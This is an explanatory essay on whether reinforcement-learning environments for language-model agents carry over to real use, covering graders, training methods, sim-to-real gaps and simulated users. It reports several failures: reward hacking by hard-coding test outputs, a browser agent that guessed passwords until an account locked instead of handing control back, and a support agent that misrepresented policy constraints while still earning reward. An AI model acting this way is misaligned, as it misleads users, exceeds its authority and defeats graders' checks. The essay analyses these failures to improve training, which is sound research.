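# Does reinforcement-learning training carry over to the real-world use of AI models?

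## What is an RL training environment, and what would count as transfer to real use?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and error. The model tries a task, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, do this in RL environments, which are constructed settings that include tasks, tools the model can use and an automatic scorer. The first environments covered coding and mathematics, and later ones added office work such as filing expense reports. Customers then use the finished model on work that nobody constructed for it. If most of the skill learned in the environments carries over to that work, developers can keep making models more useful by building more environments, but if little does, they also need data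 from actual use.

### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, starts with pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text and trains the model to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) documents the whole process for an openly released model, which was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the closed model Claude Opus 5 in the range above 10 trillion.

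A pretrained model can continue almost any document, including source code, but has had little practice at finishing a task. After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam on curated code, science and long documents. It then gave the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, mainly to settle the format of its answers and tool calls. During four weeks of RL, the model then made more than 100 million attempts at tasks from a pool of nearly one million. OpenAI also credits RL with teaching its reasoning models to reason. Developers who release their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, publish much more about their environments than makers of closed models, who publish little.

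### One coding task, from bug report to weight update

Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug in an online shop's software that applies a discount code twice when a customer reloads the basket page. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research organisation Epoch AI, define the *environment* as the actions open to the model plus everything that determines their effects. Here that means the operating system, the shop's files and the commands for editing and running them. The *task* is a prompt plus a *grader*, which is the test suite, rule or judging model that turns an attempt into a reward. Many papers call the grader a verifier. People also commonly use "RL environment" loosely to mean the environment and task together, including the grader.

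Reflection's main method for building an environment starts from a change that programmers once made to a real repository, which is a project's folder of code together with its history. Software agents restore the repository to its state before the change, work out how to install and run it, and write a grader. The grader must fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is applied, and tests that passed before must still pass. Reflection also removes the later history, where a model could look up the answer. In the format that *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses, the finished environment is a folder containing an instruction file, a recipe for setting up the machine, a reference solution, test scripts and a configuration file with resource limits.

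A language model only produces text, so it needs a *harness* to act. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it can see at a given moment) and passes on its actions. To start an attempt, the harness sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to search the files for "discount", and the harness runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then opens a file, edits two lines, runs the tests it can see and reports that the bug is gone. One attempt is a *rollout*, and its full record is a *trajectory*. Across all kinds of task in Beam's RL run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour.

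Graders usually score the final state, meaning the files as the attempt left them, and not the model's closing report. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent can write that it has booked your flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Some graders receive more than the final state. According to *Veritas* (2026), the grader for τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, receives the messages as well as the database before and after the attempt.

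In the shop example, Reflection's procedure would copy the model's edit to a separate environment and run tests there to check that the discount applies once after a reload and that everything else still works. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if the edit passes and 0 if it fails. A judging model then checks passing edits for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as by hard-coding the output a test expects. If the judge flags the edit, its correctness score drops to zero.

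Last comes the change to the weights. The model, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in each situation, is the *policy*. Training looks for weights θ that make the expected reward as large as possible. In the notation of *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), with the two averages folded into one:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], where x ~ D and y ~ πθ(· | x)

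Here x is a task from a pool D, y is what the policy π produces for it, and r is the reward. J is the average reward over the pool, so a task that comes up twice as often counts twice as much. A task outside the pool has no weight, so any improvement on it is a by-product of training on the tasks in the pool.

A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) improves the model by comparing its attempts at the same task. Say the model makes eight attempts at the discount bug and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempts score 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below. GRPO usually rescales these differences by their spread. It then makes the actions in the two passing attempts more likely and the actions in the six failures less likely. The basic version gives every action in an attempt equal credit, so a pointless detour in a passing attempt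 gets as much credit as the line that fixed the bug.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model sometimes solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested that a developer might discard a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

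A single update pools many such groups. For its coding agents, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports batches of 1,024 attempts, 64 at each of 16 tasks. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which one service generates attempts, a second program computes the update, and a third carries attempts to the second and new weights back to the first. Ideally, all the attempts would be *on-policy data*, meaning data produced by the current version of the model in training. But waiting for the slowest attempt leaves expensive hardware idle, so developers accept some attempts from older versions. In Beam's run, the average token came from a version five updates old.

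### What the model meets in training, and what it meets in use

The pool D stands for the *training distribution*, which is the mix of tasks and conditions a model meets in training and how often each occurs. It can be very large. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 147 environments with a total of 2,201,439 tasks. During the run, the developers kept shifting the mix towards tasks on which the model was making progress, so the frequencies changed.

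The training distribution includes the conditions a model works under as well as its tasks. A model trained in only one harness may come to depend on that harness's tool names and message formats. For this reason, *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) treats the harness as part of the training distribution and describes varying it deliberately.

The *deployment distribution* is the corresponding mix in real use. Developers choose the training distribution, while users produce the deployment distribution by asking for what they need. Their requests are often vaguer and come without a test suite to check whether the job is done. A request is *out-of-distribution* when it is a different kind of request from those in training, not just a new instance of the same kind. In an example from MIT News, a home robot trained in a factory may fail to scrub the sink in a user's kitchen. Roboticists,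 who have known about this problem for longer, call the loss of performance between a simulator and the real setting the *sim-to-real gap*.

### Four things that "generalisation" can mean

A model that has trained on the discount bug and thousands of tasks like it might meet any of the following.

The model might be given a **new instance of a trained task**, such as fixing a rounding error in an invoicing package it has never seen. The task still lies within the training distribution because the bug report, tools and hidden tests are of the same kinds as in training.

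The model might face a **harder version** of the task. The harness and grading stay the same, but the bug comes from an interaction between six files and two services, and a skilled programmer would need a day to find it. Whether this is out-of-distribution depends on how hard the hardest training tasks were.

The model might face a **new environment that needs the same skill**. For example, an engineer at a retailer asks for help with a discount bug in a private codebase, through an editor plug-in with unfamiliar tools. The bug report is a chat message that describes the symptom wrongly, and the code has no tests. The model still has to trace a wrong behaviour to its cause, but almost everything else about the task differs from training.

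Or the model might face a **new kind of work**. The same retailer wants to know whether to replace its discount system, and asks for a design that the payments team would accept. The model will have to read code to answer, but the customer is no longer asking it to find and repair a fault.

The distinctions are not sharp, and a real request can be both harder than the training tasks and in a new environment. They still matter because RL training could easily generalise to the rounding error but not to the redesign.

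### The share that carries over

*Transfer* is a change in performance on untrained tasks caused by training on other tasks. The change can be negative. Nobody can build an environment for every job, so the trained tasks are like scattered points on a map of all the work people might want, with gaps between them. Suppose a developer trains a model to fix discount bugs in Python and Java, and it also gets better at fixing them in Go, which the training tasks didn't include. That improvement fills part of the gap without anyone building an environment for Go. *Smoothing by transfer* is a descriptive name for this partial filling of gaps, which happens because skill spreads to similar untrained tasks.

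The question about real use then comes down to a fraction:

share carried over = (gain in real use) ÷ (gain on the training distribution)

Suppose RL raises a model's success rate from 40% to 70% on its training distribution, a gain of 30 points, and from 30% to 42% on the jobs that users bring, a gain of 12. The share of the gain that carries over is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. If the whole gain had carried over, the model would succeed on 60% of real jobs, so 18 points are missing. Real-world data would have to supply whatever is needed to recover them. Records of actual use could provide jobs that no environment covers, the frequency of each kind of job, and some indication of what users accept as success. How many of the 18 points a small amount of such data can recover is a separate question from how much of the gain carried over without it.

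The fraction is hard to measure. Most real work has no grader, so a researcher has to choose a substitute measure, such as whether the user keeps the code, and then the two gains may not be on the same scale. The researcher also has to test the pre-RL model on the same real work. Otherwise, the fraction will include gains that came from better pretraining. The fraction probably also varies by use. It could be close to 1 for routine bug fixes and close to 0 for redesigns.

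In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in the laboratory, using unfamiliar test environments as a stand-in for real use. They train a model in one environment, then measure how much it has improved since before training, both in that environment (the "held-in" gain) and on average across environments absent from training (the "held-out" gain). Dividing the held-out gain by the held-in gain gives something like the share above.

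### Why a high test score can leave the question open

Developers normally set some tasks aside for testing. A good result on these rules out plain memorisation of the answers, but the model may still be relying on patterns common to the training and test tasks, since both are produced in the same way. Suppose that in every repository used for these tasks, the first file named in the bug report is the one with the fault. Training and testing will both reward going straight to that file. In the retailer's codebase, where the engineer's message names the wrong file, this habit will mislead the model, and developers could not have foreseen the problem from the test score. Surge AI, which sells RL environments and so has a commercial interest in the subject, makes the same point about held-out splits in general, that they share the features the policy may be exploiting.

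A public benchmark can differ less from the training environment than expected. Barber and Denain note that the same environments can be used for both training and benchmarking. The coding episodes in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* are issues from benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from popular Python projects. *ClawLoop* (2026) uses one harness for both training and evaluation so that the two distributions match. This is sensible for comparing training methods, but the test can't show what happens when the harness changes.

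Developers remove test questions from their training data, but this protection is also limited. Reflection compares training texts with test texts by breaking each into overlapping strings of seven characters, and treats two texts as duplicates if they share at least 80% of their combined distinct strings. It acknowledges in its report that paraphrases and translations can get through. Even a perfect filter of this kind would remove only copies. A new bug with a familiar format, tools and style of hidden test would pass the filter, even though it would be another instance of a task the model was trained on.

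So two models can both improve from 40% to 70% on such a test while one gains 28 points in real use and the other gains 2. To tell them apart, evaluators have to test both on work that differs from the training tasks in the same ways that real work does.

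## How do training environments differ from the work models are used for?

Fixing the retailer's discount bug took the same skill as fixing the one in training, but almost everything else was different. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort such differences into four channels: what the model observes, what actions it can take, how the world responds to them, and what earns a reward.

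They take the channels from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of RL, in which an agent repeatedly observes, acts, moves to a new state and collects a reward. For the discount bug, the observations are the report and the files the model opens, and the actions are its searches, edits and test runs. What the computer does after each command is the *transition*. The reward is 1 for an edit that passes. For a policy π, Liu and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as

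G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψ is a single performance measure, such as the success rate, taken in the simulation (s) and in the real setting (r).

This gap is related to, but different from, the share of a gain that carries over. In the earlier example, the gap grew from 10 points before RL (40% against 30%) to 28 points after it (70% against 42%), and that 18-point increase is the part of the gain that failed to carry over. If the gap had stayed at 10 points, the whole gain would have carried over, even though the model would still do worse at real work than in training.

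Liu and colleagues propose a research agenda and don't measure the size of each difference. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this. Their group shares two members with Liu's. They collected 199 tasks that each require using a tool correctly, altered them in 22 ways, and tested 21 models. They based each alteration on a bug report from real agent software or on a published study. The models were small by current standards (up to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini), so the results indicate which differences cause trouble more reliably than how much trouble they cause for a frontier model.

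### What the model observes

Typos and rephrased requests lowered scores by less than 5 percentage points on average in these tests. Missing information seems to be a much bigger problem.

Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service with more than 25 tools and several users with different permissions. In one task, the agent has to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request included the calendar's exact identifier, but 41% when it only described the calendar in ordinary language. Bob has several calendars, and agents that failed often took the first match without checking it, or made up an identifier. Turing sells RL environments and doesn't name the models or the number of attempts behind these two figures, so the exact size of the drop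 is uncertain.

The two results are compatible because a request with a typo still contains nearly everything the model needs, whereas a request that refers to "Bob's project calendar" leaves out the identifier, which the model has to find. If every training request supplied the identifier, the model would never earn a reward for looking one up.

Models also make more errors calling tools when users write in a language other than English. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and the rate for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese when the software expected English.

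Sometimes information a model needs appears in only one of its inputs. In *From RL to IRL*, a talk about training browser agents at Amazon's AGI Lab, Mishra (2026) showed a recording from an early training run in which an agent had to enter and submit an expense. The page also carried an advertisement with its own Submit button. The agent received a screenshot and the DOM, the browser's structured description of the page. The word "sponsored" was part of the advertisement's image, so it appeared in the screenshot but not in the DOM. The agent clicked the advertisement's button, landed on a different website and began filling in personal details, which Mishra said he hoped it had invented.

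### What actions it has

Training environments usually offer a short list of tools with distinct names. A company that connects an agent to its own systems may end up with several tools that do nearly the same thing. Zhou and colleagues collected bug reports, including one in which OpenAI's software for building agents froze when two servers offered tools with the same name. When the researchers added a duplicate or near-duplicate tool to their test tasks, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points.

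Misleading labels lowered performance more, by about 40 points on average. For example, a model would choose a tool whose name ended in "Fast" or "Budget" even though its description listed a higher cost. Zhou and colleagues count this as a reward difference because cost and speed affect how good a choice is in deployment. But they changed the text that the model reads about its tools, so the 40-point drop doesn't measure how far training rewards depart from what users want.

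Turing examined 500 failed tool calls. In 51% of them, the agent chose the right tool but gave it the wrong arguments, such as setting a role to "admin" when the calendar only accepts "owner". In another 23%, it chose the wrong tool.

Actions also have different consequences in training. A developer can throw away a simulated mailbox after every attempt, but nobody can recall an email that has reached a customer. Mishra lists several assumptions of ordinary RL training that fail in real use, including that "actions are cheap" and that autonomy is always good. A browser agent at work can often hand control back to its user, and sometimes it should, but a training environment with no one to take over can't reward the model for doing so.

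### How the world responds

In another of Mishra's recordings, the agent entered the expense correctly and clicked Submit, but its session had expired and a sign-in page appeared. The agent did not know the password but reasoned that it could infer one. When its first guess failed, it decided to fix the problem without handing off the task, and kept guessing until the site blocked the account.

Guessing is a reasonable strategy when failures have no lasting effect. Training systems often create these conditions by accident because, as Mishra explains, developers commonly reset the environment or restart the attempt when the infrastructure fails. His team instead passes the error to the model and expects it to recover by refreshing the page, waiting, backtracking or asking the user. In a recording from later in training, the agent ignored the advertisement, recognised that the session had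 expired and handed the sign-in to the user. The recordings are hand-picked, so they illustrate the failure and the repair but don't show how common either is.

Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler version of the problem. They made the model's first tool call return an error, such as a timeout, and gave credit if the model then made the correct call. Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average. They also examined the 808 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on clean examples. The model gave up in 47% of them, often telling the user to try again later, and made a wrong call in the rest.

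The small model often stopped too early, while Amazon's agent carried on for too long. Whether an agent should try again depends on the error, since a timeout usually justifies another attempt but a refused login often doesn't. The scoring in *AgentRobustBench* doesn't distinguish between these errors, so a model earns full credit for retrying after an authorisation error too.

Their results also allow a rough check on whether training under clean conditions helps when tools fail. ToolRL, a published recipe that applies RL to clean examples of tool use, raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from 57% to 70% on clean tasks. When the first call failed, however, its accuracy was about 37% before training and 33% after, calculated by subtracting the reported drops. For a Llama model, clean accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, while accuracy after an error stayed at about 33–34%.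 With 199 underlying tasks, the small declines may be noise, but there is no sign that the gain carried over in either model. The outcome probably depends on the recipe, since MUA-RL, which trains on longer conversations with simulated users, beat its Qwen starting model after an error at 8 and 32 billion parameters, though not at 14 billion.

Larger models weren't reliably better at coping with errors. Qwen3-32B lost 38 points when the first call failed, and Qwen3-8B lost 29.

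### What earns a reward

A grader checks only some of the things a user cares about. Mishra gives the example of an agent that files an expense report and also sends the CEO a resignation letter on the user's behalf. If the grader only checks whether the expense is in a database, the agent still gets full marks.

Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, report a less far-fetched case from a customer-support environment at Uber AI Solutions. When rewards depended only on the final outcome, they found that the agent misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward. They also found fabrication in about 3.8% of episodes. An agent could, for instance, issue the correct refund while telling the customer something false about the refund policy, and checking the refund record would not reveal this. The figures come from the people who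 built the environment, and the paper explains little about how they were obtained. The figures are therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs.

Even sound unit tests can miss differences in code quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some involve better engineering trade-offs. All of them receive the same reward. Liu and colleagues note that rewards based on accuracy alone often omit cost and delay, which matter to a paying customer.

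Rewards can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's work. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint by writing code. When rendering the picture timed out, the attempt got a reward of zero, the same as a terrible painting, and the developer had to exclude those attempts from training. In another environment, where the task was to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. Adding a model to judge the picture didn't solve the problem.

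### Longer jobs and missing resources

Some differences affect all four channels, most obviously the length of the task. Beam's median attempt took about 12 minutes, whereas a real project can take weeks, and errors accumulate over a long job. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 82% of ten-step jobs but only 13% of hundred-step jobs. This calculation is pessimistic because a long job also gives the model time to notice and repair its mistakes, but a model trained mainly on short tasks gets little practice at doing so.

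Long tasks are also expensive to train on. A developer comparing 64 attempts at a day-long task has to pay for 64 days of work and wait at least a day for the rewards. But Barber and Denain found growing interest in longer tasks.

The mismatch may be modest for much of today's coding work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own model, Composer. They write that most interactions are still fairly short and that users react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. They expect this to change as agents work for hours in the background.

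Training environments also typically contain everything the model needs and little else. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark without several of these conveniences. In one task, the model has to forecast China's GDP without being given the data or a tool for getting them. It must find the World Bank's online service and work out how to combine it with its own code. Other tasks involve dirty datasets that the model must clean before analysing, or search requests in which the user misremembers a detail. GPT-5 got about 46% of the 437 tasks right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 37%.

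Both models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The tasks are also difficult in other ways, so low scores don't measure the effect of the missing conveniences alone. *AgentGym2* still gives every task a short, definite answer, which makes grading easy but is often missing in real work.

In other respects, a training environment can offer less than a workplace. A programmer who finds a puzzling line of code at work can look up the discussion that led to it or ask the colleague who wrote it. The colleague is harder to supply in an environment than the written discussion. One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed said coding environments are moving from a bare repository with tests towards a set-up that includes GitHub, an issue tracker and a code editor.

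### The person on the other side

Cursor is unusually well placed to compare training with use because it both trains a model and runs the editor in which people use it. Jackson and colleagues consider code much easier to simulate faithfully than robotics, but they still find some mismatch between training and use. They say the user is the hardest part to model: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Cursor has a commercial reason to stress this difficulty, since it also trains on feedback from live users, which competitors without such a product would struggle to do.

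In training environments that simulate a user, a second language model usually plays that role. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulators with 451 real people on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users than with people. The simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. The benchmark's automatic rewards were unrelated to the quality that people perceived. This last result is the most worrying for training, because RL could keep increasing such a reward without improving the service for customers.

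In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied the retail tasks of the same benchmark with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

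The two studies found errors in opposite directions on hard tasks. Both found that a model playing a customer behaves differently from a real customer, even in a shop, where conversations are short and requests are simple. A client who hasn't decided what they want would presumably be harder to imitate.

A real user also affects what the agent can do. In Mishra's later recording, the "user" who signed in was another agent, which entered the correct password and promptly returned control. A person might be in a meeting, have forgotten the password, or decide not to submit the expense after all.

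### What developers buy, and why

Developers could narrow many of these gaps by paying for better environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for an informal newsletter piece, which gives some idea of the cost. AI companies build some environments themselves and buy others from specialised start-ups or from data suppliers such as Surge and Turing. Companies that make widely used software are also natural partners, because they know how their products behave.

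A simulated copy of a website costs around $20,000, according to a figure Barber and Denain cite from the research firm SemiAnalysis. One interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack at about $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. Cheap copies can be a waste of money. A researcher at an AI lab complained that many suppliers have a model hastily write a buggy clone of a website, which is useless for training. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so several labs may well train on the same environment, which would leave the same gaps in their models' training.

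Buyers care most about resistance to reward hacking. They also want tasks that draw on common skills and vary in difficulty, so that those the model can't yet solve become learnable as it improves. Suppliers find it hard to maintain quality as they produce more tasks, mainly because they have to manage more contractors and check their work. Interviewees also mentioned fidelity to customers' work, and one researcher wanted task writers to know how people use these tools. But an environment that resembles real work is close to useless for RL if its grader is unreliable, while a model can still learn something from a somewhat artificial environment with a reliable grader.

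The scale of RL makes automatic grading almost unavoidable. Grading Beam's 100 million attempts by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken more than 8 million hours, or roughly 4,000 years of full-time work. A developer can use a model to grade work that has no definite answer, but its grades may be wrong.

Ease of grading affects which jobs get into the training distribution. Turing says it chose calendars partly because their outcomes are measurable, since a short database query can establish whether Alice now has access. *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, a benchmark with 1,150 tasks in eight areas of business, also uses queries to check the final state of synthetic company databases. Ease of grading also helps explain why mathematics and coding came before office work. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs concentrate on what is both valuable and quantifiable. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder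 of OpenAI, has suggested that researchers also model environments on the tests they want to do well on.

A developer can have a very large collection of office tasks with few that resemble office work without a checkable result. For example, it is easy to grade whether a model updated a customer's record correctly, but hard to grade its decision about whether to tell the customer about a delay today or wait for a new delivery date. That decision may matter more than the record update.

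### Which work can developers simulate?

Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, uses this problem to explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics so much more than other professions. His first example is a robot that the company Figure trained to walk in simulation. Figure reported that the real robot could then walk without further adjustment. Walking is easy to simulate because the floor doesn't react to the robot in complicated ways. Hammering a nail is harder to simulate because the simulator has to get the forces and friction between hand and hammer right. If the simulator is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that only works in simulation.

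Lee groups code and mathematics with walking as things that can be simulated. A programming language has precise rules about what each program does, so a program behaves in training much as it does elsewhere. In mathematics, a model can write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But almost every white-collar profession, he argues, involves dealing with other people and the wider world, which are almost impossible to simulate. Developers must then use slower and more expensive sources of data, which limits how quickly models can replace people in those professions. He therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

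The evidence from Cursor and τ-bench supports his claim that people are the difficult part. Extending that claim to whole professions is less well supported, because a profession includes a mix of tasks, some much easier to simulate than others.

Some legal tasks are easier to reproduce in training than others. A model might search 500 contracts for clauses that apply if the company changes hands, check whether the cases cited in a brief exist, or calculate a filing deadline. The documents stay the same whatever the model does, and a grader can compare the result with a known answer. Drafting a clause is harder to grade, although lawyers could write a rubric for a judging model. Negotiation is harder to simulate, because the simulation would have to realistically reproduce the behavior of both the other side's lawyer, who responds to every draft, and the client, who may accept a worse clause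 in order to sign by Friday.

Some sales tasks are also easier to simulate than others. Developers can build a fake customer database and ask a model to find every account whose contract expires next month, prepare a quote or record the result of a call. Barber and Denain report growing demand for this kind of environment. Developers can also simulate a buyer, but a real buyer's decision may depend on next year's budget or on a rival's offer that the salesperson never hears about, and it may take six months. If simulated shoppers are too easily pleased, simulated buyers may be too, and a model trained with them could learn a pitch that works mainly in simulation.

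Some parts of software work are also hard to simulate. A test environment can run the same code a retailer uses to calculate discounts, but it may not reproduce Black Friday traffic or an outage at the payment processor. It also can't easily show whether the payments team will accept a new design, or whether the engineer who asked for a quick fix would have preferred a proper one. Mathematics has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

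These gaps haven't kept coding agents from being useful. Lee himself writes that they have revolutionised programming, and that programmers increasingly describe the code they want and leave the agent to write it. The programmer still deals with colleagues and decides what to build. A lawyer could work with a model in the same way, handling the client and the negotiation while the model reads the contracts. So the difficulty of simulating people is a stronger reason to doubt that models will soon replace whole professions than to doubt that they will greatly change how people in those professions work. How much their work could change depends on how much time a lawyer or salesperson spends on tasks that developers can simulate.

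The argument also depends on how well skills transfer between tasks. In Calendar Gym, a model might learn to look up which of Bob's calendars a request refers to before changing anything. If it then also checks which of two clients named Bob a lawyer means, the developer has improved the model's legal work without simulating a law firm. If the model only makes such checks with calendars, someone has to simulate the law firm too, or find the training data elsewhere.

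## Why might training on some tasks improve others, and when should it fail?

When a model learns to check which of a user's calendars a request refers to, it practises the more general skill of noticing that a description fits several things and looking up the right one before acting. RL adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so an update that makes the model more likely to check which calendar a user means can also make it more likely to check which client a lawyer means. How much the training carries over depends on how much the model's internal processing of the two tasks overlaps.

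### A simple model of smoothing

The following formula is an illustration, not a measured law. Suppose that the gain on a task shrinks steadily with its distance from the trained tasks:

gain(d) = g₀ × exp(−d/L)

Here g₀ is the gain on the trained tasks, d is a task's distance from them, and L is the distance at which about 37% of the gain remains. A larger L means skill spreads further. The exponential shape is assumed for simplicity, and distance between tasks has no natural unit.

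Suppose RL adds 40 points on trained tasks. Suppose also that 50% of real use is on tasks like those in training, 30% is on tasks at distance 1, and 20% is on tasks at distance 3.

| Share of real use | Distance | Gain if L = 1 | Gain if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 30% | 1 | 14.7 | 28.7 |
| 20% | 3 | 2.0 | 14.7 |
| Weighted average | | 24.8 | 31.5 |
| Share carried over | | 62% | 79% |

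Most of the 62% comes from assuming that half of real use matches training. On the other half, a model with L = 1 keeps 24% of the trained gain, and one with L = 3 keeps 58%.

The example also gives a rough estimate of how much new environments help. In this example, a developer gains less from covering one more kind of task when skill spreads further. Building environments for the 30% of use at distance 1 raises the average gain by 7.6 points when L = 1 but by only 3.4 points when L = 3.

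### One weak step can spoil a job

A model's average score over tasks can be high while it still fails at long jobs, because a job usually needs every step to work. Suppose RL has made nine steps of a ten-step job 99% reliable, but the tenth, which no training environment covered, succeeds 60% of the time. In the retailer's discount bug, the tenth step might be asking the engineer which page she meant. If the steps are independent and the model can't repair a mistake, the whole job succeeds about 55% of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.6).

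The steps in this job succeed 95% of the time on average. Perfecting the nine trained steps would raise the job's success rate to only 60%, while raising the untrained step's success rate to 80% would bring the job's to 73%.

Steps that training barely improved can also appear in most jobs, even if they are a minority of all steps. If they make up a fifth of all steps and each job consists of ten steps drawn at random, about 89% of jobs will include at least one. Real jobs are less random than this, and agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, but the share of the gain that carries over on single steps could still predict poorly the share that carries over on whole jobs.

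### When training and use reward different things

The smoothing model treats distance as a single number. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, split the problem into parts. They studied binary classification, in which a rule sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. The rule learns from a *source* domain and then has to work in a *target* domain. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, their bound is

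ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

For example, a model might read a proposed bug fix and predict whether it is acceptable. A fix counts as acceptable in training if it passes the hidden tests, and in use if the project's maintainers would merge it. The term on the left, ε_T(h), is the error rate of rule h in use. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error rate in training, which the developer can measure and reduce.

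The second term, half of d, measures how much training inputs differ from real ones, as far as the rules the model could learn can distinguish them. For each pair of rules, we can compare how often the two disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on real ones. The term is the largest difference for any pair. Suppose that one rule relies on the first file named in the bug report, another traces the fault, and they give the same answer throughout training but different answers on 30% of real fixes. The term is then at least 0.3, and training doesn't reward the better rule more than the other. Developers can estimate this term from the inputs alone, without knowing the right answers.

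The last term, λ, is the smallest total of training error and real error that any single rule could achieve. It stays large when success is judged differently in training and in real use. Suppose the fixes come from the same mix in both settings, but the tests and the maintainers give different verdicts on 20% of them. No rule can match both verdicts on those fixes, so λ is at least 0.2. A model that predicts the test results perfectly will be wrong about the maintainers' verdicts 20% of the time. The developer has to change what earns the reward, because more training on the same test results won't help, and neither will more realistic repositories when the inputs already match.

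Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small in practice, which is plausible for their examples, since a noun is still a noun when the text changes from news to email. The expectation looks much less safe for RL graders, because Uber's support agent often earned a reward while misrepresenting constraints.

The bound can't give a useful number for a large language model, because such a model can represent rules that recognise whether an input comes from training or from use. This lowers λ, because a single model could pass the tests in training and satisfy the maintainers in use. It also raises d, because two rules could agree throughout training and disagree everywhere else. In the extreme case, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. A large value means that good transfer isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that transfer will fail, because the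 bound is only an upper limit on the error.

Adding real data shrinks both problem terms. If training gives weight α to errors on real examples and 1 − α to errors on source examples, the weighted error differs from the real error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). A weight of one half halves this limit. But when there are only a few real examples, weighting them heavily can mislead the model by chance. The best weight depends on how much data there is of each kind, and only experiments can show how much a small amount of real data helps in practice.

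### How small simulator errors grow

Classifying a bug fix is a single decision, but an agent makes many in a row, and each affects what it sees next. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, worked out how accurate a simulator must be in this case. Their simulation lemma compares a simulator with the real setting when both have the same possible states. Suppose that every transition probability and every average reward in the simulator is within α of its true value. For a policy's average reward per step over T steps to be within ε of its real value, it is enough that α is of the order of

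(ε / (N × T × G))²

where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible average reward. If everything else stays fixed, doubling the length of the task means that the simulator's errors must be four times smaller.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a version that is easier to work with. Suppose that at every step the simulator assigns at most 1% of the probability to the wrong next states, for example because its sessions never expire while real sessions expire at 1% of steps. After t steps, the simulated and real distributions over states overlap by at least 0.99ᵗ, which is about 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. If the grader gives 0 or 1 according to the final state, the simulated and real success rates could differ by up to 10 points on a ten-step task and up to 63 points on a hundred-step task.

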